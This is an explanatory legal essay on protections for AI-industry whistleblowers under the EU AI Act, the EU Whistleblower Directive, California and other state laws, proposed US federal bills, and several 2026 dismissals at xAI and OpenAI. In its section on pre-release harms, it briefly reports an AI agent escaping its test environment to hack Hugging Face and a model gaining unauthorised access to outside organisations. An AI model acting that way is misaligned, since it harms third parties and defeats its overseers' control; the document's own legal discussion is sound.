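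The AI Office invited a wider range of reports than the law protects. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, it welcomed reports of possible violations and also of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page uses the phrase "harmful practices or other violations", which could mean that the harmful practices must also be violations. The law protects whistleblowers from retaliation only for reports of breaches. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no rule gets confidentiality, but if her employer identifies her, it may be free to dismiss her. She could argue that the AI Office's own wording gave her reasonable grounds to think her report was within scope. That argument has some force, but it would be unwise to rely on it before a court has accepted it.

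### The months before August 2026

The duties on providers of new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but Article 87 did not take effect until a year later. When the tool opened, the Commission warned in its FAQ that there was "no legal protection against retaliation by your employer" for breaking an NDA to report a breach of the Act (quoted in Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025). For more than eight months, most people who used the tool could rely only on the AI Office to keep their names secret.

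Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, thought some of them had better protection than this suggests. In an overview written before the tool opened, Koivula and Koch pointed out that the Directive already covered product safety, consumer protection, data protection and information security. An employee who reported that a chatbot leaked personal data would have been protected under data protection law, whatever the AI Act's timetable. Pingen also accepts this in an account of the Commission's position.

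The AI Whistleblower Initiative went further and argued that the Directive covered all breaches of the AI Act from the start, because the Act is itself a product-safety law. This is less convincing, because the Directive protects reports of breaches of the particular EU laws listed in its annex, not reports about product safety in general. The EU has amended the Directive several times to add new laws, and the AI Act was not among the amending acts in the December 2024 version. If the Directive had already covered the Act, Article 87 would have been largely unnecessary.

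### Does the EU protect reports of lawful dangers?

The Directive has no equivalent of the American test of a substantial and specific danger. Whether it helps an employee who fears a dangerous model depends on how many dangers the AI Act makes unlawful. The Act covers a good many for the most advanced models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm, such as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control.

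A company that knows about such a risk and does little to reduce it may therefore be in breach, even if no law forbids the model's particular abilities. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example would have a much stronger case in Dublin than in San Francisco. She could report that the company had found a serious cyber risk and chosen safeguards its own staff thought were easy to bypass. The company might reply that tens of millions of dollars in damage is not large-scale harm, but she would need only reasonable grounds for thinking it was.

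Illinois and New York directly protect reports of danger, which matters when a company has complied with the Act but some danger remains. An engineer in Paris who thinks the model is still too dangerous to release has no breach to report, while a colleague in Chicago with the same fear may be protected. The EU has narrowed the gap that Kiefer and others described by making more kinds of dangerous conduct unlawful. This is a large improvement, but an employee's protection still depends on how regulators and courts interpret the company's duties.

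The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes those duties more specific. The code is voluntary, and a provider can follow its safety chapter to comply with the rules on systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a provider following the chapter is supposed to release a model only when all systemic risks are at acceptable levels. If a company signed the code and then ignored its own risk assessment, an employee would have good evidence that it breached the Act, although breaking the code is not itself unlawful.

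The code contains little about whistleblowing. Measure 8.3, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), gives examples of a healthy risk culture, such as a company telling its workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and publishing the policy on its website. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds that this measure does not affect obligations under the Directive and Article 87. The code gives staff no new rights, but it may help them learn about their existing ones.

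### Models that cause harm before release

Many of the risks that worry staff at AI companies arise before a model is released to the public. Koivula and Koch thought it unclear whether the protection would cover risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies.

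Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Some lawyers reply that the Act exempts research, which would mean it does not cover testing. If they are right, an employee who reports poor containment during a test may not be describing a breach. She could still be protected, because protection depends on whether she had reasonable grounds for her belief, and it would be hard to call her unreasonable while the AI Office is investigating similar conduct.

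A report about an older model may also describe conduct that is not yet unlawful. According to Wilson Sonsini, providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

### Uneven national law and national security

All the member states had adopted laws to implement the Directive by July 2025, but Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found several of these laws deficient, including in their scope and their protection against retaliation. States also differ in how far they let people go public. When Koivula and Koch wrote, Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not designated anyone to receive reports about AI.

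Some legal scholars expected that reports to national authorities would carry the strongest protection. But Article 6(4) of the Directive gives people who report to an EU body the same protection as people who report to a national authority. A court would still apply that protection through national law, so a badly drafted national statute could weaken it.

The Directive also leaves national security to the member states and does not override their rules on classified information. Koivula and Koch note that the courts interpret the exception for defence and security procurement strictly. Even so, Article 87 might not cover an employee who works on a classified government contract.

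### Staff in California

The largest gap concerns employees outside the EU, who build most of the models. Anyone in the world may use the AI Office's tool, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative says that an employee in California will not get EU protection from retaliation. The Initiative compares the tool to the SEC's whistleblower programme, which gave 20% of its awards to people outside the United States in 2021. Unlike the AI Office, however, the SEC pays for information.

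Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive protects workers only if EU law governs the working relationship. On their reading, it protects people who work in the EU, even under a foreign contract, and people abroad with an EU employment contract, regardless of citizenship. The Directive has no article on this point, so the exact limits are uncertain, but a researcher in San Francisco with an ordinary Californian contract is clearly not covered.

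American law does not make up for this. Neither California's section 1102.5 nor SB 53 clearly protects someone who reports a breach of European law to EU authorities. The AI Whistleblower Initiative suggests that she might qualify for SEC protection if the company materially misled its shareholders, but she would have to follow a separate procedure. In practice, her main safeguard is still the AI Office's promise of confidentiality, as it was for Europeans before August 2026.

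### The position since August 2026

Article 87 took effect on schedule. The EU had amended the AI Act a few weeks earlier through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, but the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes neither the article nor its starting date. The amendments did change which breaches there are to report. They postponed the main duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in sensitive areas like employment, to December 2027 or August 2028, so failing to meet those duties is not yet a breach. They also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

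The AI Office can now act on the reports it receives. It can demand documents and access to models, and it can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026.

Stronger enforcement also puts sources at risk, because a company under investigation has a right to see much of the case file. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asked the Commission to better protect third parties who give it information. The draft regulation concerns AI systems, not the models underneath them, but an internal document could identify its source in an investigation of either.

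There appear to be no public figures on how many people have used the tool. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to national authorities, but this requirement does not cover reports to the AI Office.

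## The dismissals of 2026 and the proposals for reporting to regulators

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in a California state court in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim joined in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. He claims that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted Musk's instructions and rejected safety measures. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment.

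### How Kim pleads a danger as an illegality

Kim accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. SB 53's protections began in January 2026, after his dismissal, so the retaliation claim probably depends on section 1102.5, which protects employees who report lawbreaking. The complaint's wording fits that statute, since Kim says he warned repeatedly that neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from inciting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction.

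Kim was worried about a danger, but he has to present it as a crime that was about to happen. xAI could reply that no law required the tests he wanted, and that predicting a violation is different from reporting one. His case will be stronger if he can show that he told managers about particular conduct that had already broken a law. In Illinois he could have relied on the danger itself, and the EU's Whistleblower Directive expressly covers breaches that are very likely to occur. He might also win on his wrongful discharge claim, because a court could find that public policy favours warnings about weapons of mass destruction, but the outcome of such claims is hard to predict.

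### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Kim complained inside his company, which California law allows, but the dispute at OpenAI concerns alleged disclosures to outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

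The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

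OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders. The use of disappearing messages doesn't establish whether they did, since the deleted messages could also have shown that the chats were harmless.

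Charlie Bullock of LawAI declined to take a firm view of the dismissals without knowing what the three had shared. He wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups, and added that the law "probably shouldn't" protect such disclosures.

Bullock's account of the law matches the statutes. The 2024 open letter asked for an independent expert organisation to be among the recipients of staff reports, but SB 53 and the Illinois and New York laws all leave such groups out. His view of what the law should be is more debatable. A private group has no statutory duty to guard a company's secrets, which is a good reason not to let staff send documents to any group they like. But as Nolan observes, AI companies have begun to invite outside evaluators in, and OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six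 days of access after the Hugging Face hack. An employee assigned to help an evaluator has little protection if the company later decides she helped too much. When a company has engaged an evaluator, a narrower rule could protect what staff tell that evaluator about the subject of the evaluation.

The researchers might also have a claim that doesn't depend on their contacts with METR or Redwood. If they had raised dangers with their superiors and OpenAI punished them for that, the outside contacts would be a pretext. They could rely on SB 53 only if they were covered employees and their reports met its test.

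Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. According to Constantin, the lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face hack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Those warnings were internal, so they are closer to what the law protects than the contacts with METR. As of early December, there appears to be no public reply and no lawsuit by the researchers.

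Another dismissal at OpenAI shows how hard it is to prove a motive. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point to a California law, SB 497, that presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected activity. The presumption would help her only if her complaints counted as protected activity.

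### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, clause by clause

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate with two other Republicans and three Democrats, would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety, and has no thresholds for computing power or revenue.

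The bill protects reports of an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, if that danger is substantial and specific and threatens national security or the public's health or safety. In Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example, the employee could argue that safeguards her colleagues thought were easy to bypass were not an appropriate response. Bullock and Arnold think highly speculative fears about the future would probably not qualify.

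Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response, which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that a company could cite any cosmetic measure in its defence. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred. The wording is a bigger problem for early warnings, because an evaluator who finds a dangerous capability in the morning and tells her manager that afternoon can't yet say that the company has failed to respond.

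Breaches of state law don't count as AI violations. An employee who reports that a company ignored the safety framework SB 53 requires would have to rely on California law for protection, unless she could also point to a danger or a federal offence.

The bill separately protects reports of security vulnerabilities, which it defines as any lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An engineer could report careless storage of model weights without showing that anyone has stolen them or that a theft would hurt anyone. The definition concerns acquisition by a person, so it fits theft by a foreign spy better than a model breaking out of a test. An employee worried about a breakout would have to use the danger standard.

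The bill protects reports to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or private safety groups, so it would not have protected messages to METR or Redwood. It would have protected the same researchers if they had taken a qualifying concern to Casar.

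The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and it contains no immunity for disclosing trade secrets. The existing federal immunity covers only suspected violations of law. A company could therefore argue that an employee who hands over secret test results to prove a danger that breaks no law has acted unlawfully and lost her protection. A court might well reject that argument, since it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures.

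No contract, policy or condition of employment could waive a whistleblower's rights under the bill, and no company could force her into arbitration or mediation before she seeks a remedy. An NDA would not defeat her claim if she had made a protected report. A promise never to criticise the company in public would still bind her, because public criticism isn't a protected report.

A whistleblower would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If she had no final decision after 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill imposes no separate fine on the company. Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation, which would affect a large developer far more than SB 53's $10,000. They would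 also let a whistleblower keep her job during the case, and protect foreign staff whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer.

### The other federal bills

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covers independent contractors, so the improvement may be smaller than they suggest.

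The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, also contains whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues praise only "to an extent". The draft could weaken state law. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". SB 53 looks like such a law. Section 1102.5 and the Illinois and New York statutes would probably survive because they apply to employers in general. But if California could not enforce SB 53's safety duties, an employee there might have fewer violations to report under section 1102.5.

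None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. PolicySoup's legislative tracking page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the Senate bill as still in committee, and AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* lists no action on the House version after its introduction. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The defence bill has better prospects. The watchdog group POGO (2026) described it as almost done, though in October Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to add AI provisions. It is unclear whether the whistleblower amendment has survived.

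Congress also has three broader proposals before it: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer reported in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. It is unclear whether any of them protects whistleblowers. They could still help indirectly, because staff could report violations of the new federal duties to the regulator.

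### Who should receive the reports

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act lets an employee choose among many agencies but gives none of them the job of handling AI reports. LawAI recommends a hotline or a designated government office. Congress has already told agencies to set up procedures for reporting security problems in railway and road transport. An office with experience of AI security could protect the secrets it receives, and employees would know where to report. In 2025 LawAI thought the natural choice was the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was then responsible for collecting information from frontier developers.

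LawAI also suggests that Congress could address companies' concerns about secrets by protecting only reports to this office. That limit would seriously weaken the protection. An employee who told a member of Congress or the wrong agency could lose it, and if the office ignored her, she would have no other protected way to report. Congress could get much of the same benefit by requiring every agency to pass AI reports to the office securely.

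The other argument for a specialised office is expertise. Ganz and Koch write that few people outside AI companies understand the companies' technology or culture. They cite *Silicon Sentinels* (2025), a law review article by Green-Lowe, Fehrenbach and Reddish, which presents whistleblower protection as a way to manage this imbalance of information. Their guide recommends that agencies have access to technical experts, accept anonymous reports, and publish figures on cases and outcomes. It also recommends adopting the EU's deadlines for acknowledging reports and giving feedback.

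The guide also recommends legal protection for "duty speech", meaning warnings an employee gives as part of her normal work. Without such protection, an employer can argue that a safety researcher who reports a danger was only doing her job. This could matter to Kim, whose role included pressing for safety measures.

### What a study of thirty whistleblowers suggests

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for evidence on what makes people report. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. When the evidence was insufficient for an exact answer, they gave a range.

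At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, often alongside other motives. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 20% to 30% lost their jobs unjustly. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Half made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report outside it, which suggests that many people go outside only when internal reporting fails.

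Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample has serious limits. It contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded, so it can't show what separates people who report from people who stay silent. Only 13% sought anonymity, but that figure may be too low because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. The figures on retaliation may also be unrepresentative, since a dismissal makes a better news story than a report that management quietly accepted. The study is more useful as a description of what whistleblowers go through than as an estimate of how often it happens.

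Their best-known model is the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI, because staff may be giving up very lucrative careers. They argue that false tips do little harm if the office rarely acts on them, but screening them out takes staff. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and rewarded 47 people, and critics say the 30 to 50 employees who sift the tips are far too few. Beri and Baker also want the office to advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

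Rewards of this kind don't fit the problem that the 2024 letter described, because they are a share of a penalty, and a company that has broken no law won't pay one. The SEC model would encourage people to report breaches of SB 53 or a future federal statute. To encourage reports of dangers that break no law, Congress would have to fund a fixed reward or rely on the moral motives that Beri and Baker found in nearly every case.

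### Three gaps in the federal bills

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal bills but find three gaps in them: the bills leave out unpaid testers, do not mention equity, and do nothing about contracts that deter people before they speak.

The bills make an NDA unenforceable against someone who has already made a protected report, but they don't stop a company from asking staff to sign one that appears to forbid such reports. The SEC already bans such agreements in its own field, and Gitau and colleagues have drafted a similar ban for AI, covering any agreement that staff could reasonably understand as restricting protected reports. This is the easiest gap to close, and closing it would place little burden on companies. They could keep strict NDAs to protect their secrets from competitors and journalists, as long as the text made a clear exception for protected reports.

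Outside testers are harder to cover. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it omits unpaid academics and volunteers who probe models for weaknesses. It may also omit staff of evaluation organisations that work with a developer under an unpaid partnership. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They compare this to *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, in which the Supreme Court extended a securities whistleblower law to employees of a public company's contractors. A written agreement is a sensible limit, because the developer has chosen these people and can set rules for handling its secrets. The case for protecting independent researchers who test a model without permission is weaker, because a company may have good security reasons to cut off their access and a court would struggle to tell those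 reasons from retaliation.

Equity matters because it is a large share of pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Staff at private companies often can't sell shares except in sales the company controls. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets a whistleblower recover vested equity, but they note that courts have treated such losses as speculative. They also cite *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, which held that stock options are not wages. That holding counts against Lessig's 2024 argument, which depended on California treating vested options as wages.

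Sayidali and colleagues propose a sentence naming equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. It would be worth having but would not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo, whose case they use to introduce the problem. OpenAI threatened his equity because he would not sign an agreement, not because he had reported anything to a regulator. A ban on imposing silencing agreements would have helped him more.

### Whether to protect public warnings

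None of these changes would let an employee warn the public. Gitau and colleagues would allow it if official channels had failed, if she reasonably believed they would be futile or lead to retaliation, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Without such a provision, they argue, a whistleblower whose report leads to no action must stay silent or give up all protection. In a guide published the same month, Ganz and Koch, who co-wrote that proposal, advise against protecting public disclosure because such protection has no precedent in the United States.

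The lack of precedent is a reason to expect opposition in Congress, but it doesn't show that the idea is bad. LawAI raises the more serious objection that public details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. The exception for imminent danger would apply in exactly the cases where those details could do the most harm. Congress could reduce this risk by protecting the warning but not the technical details. An employee could then tell a newspaper that a model gives effective help with biological weapons and that the company knows this, but she could give the prompts and the model's answers only to the regulator.
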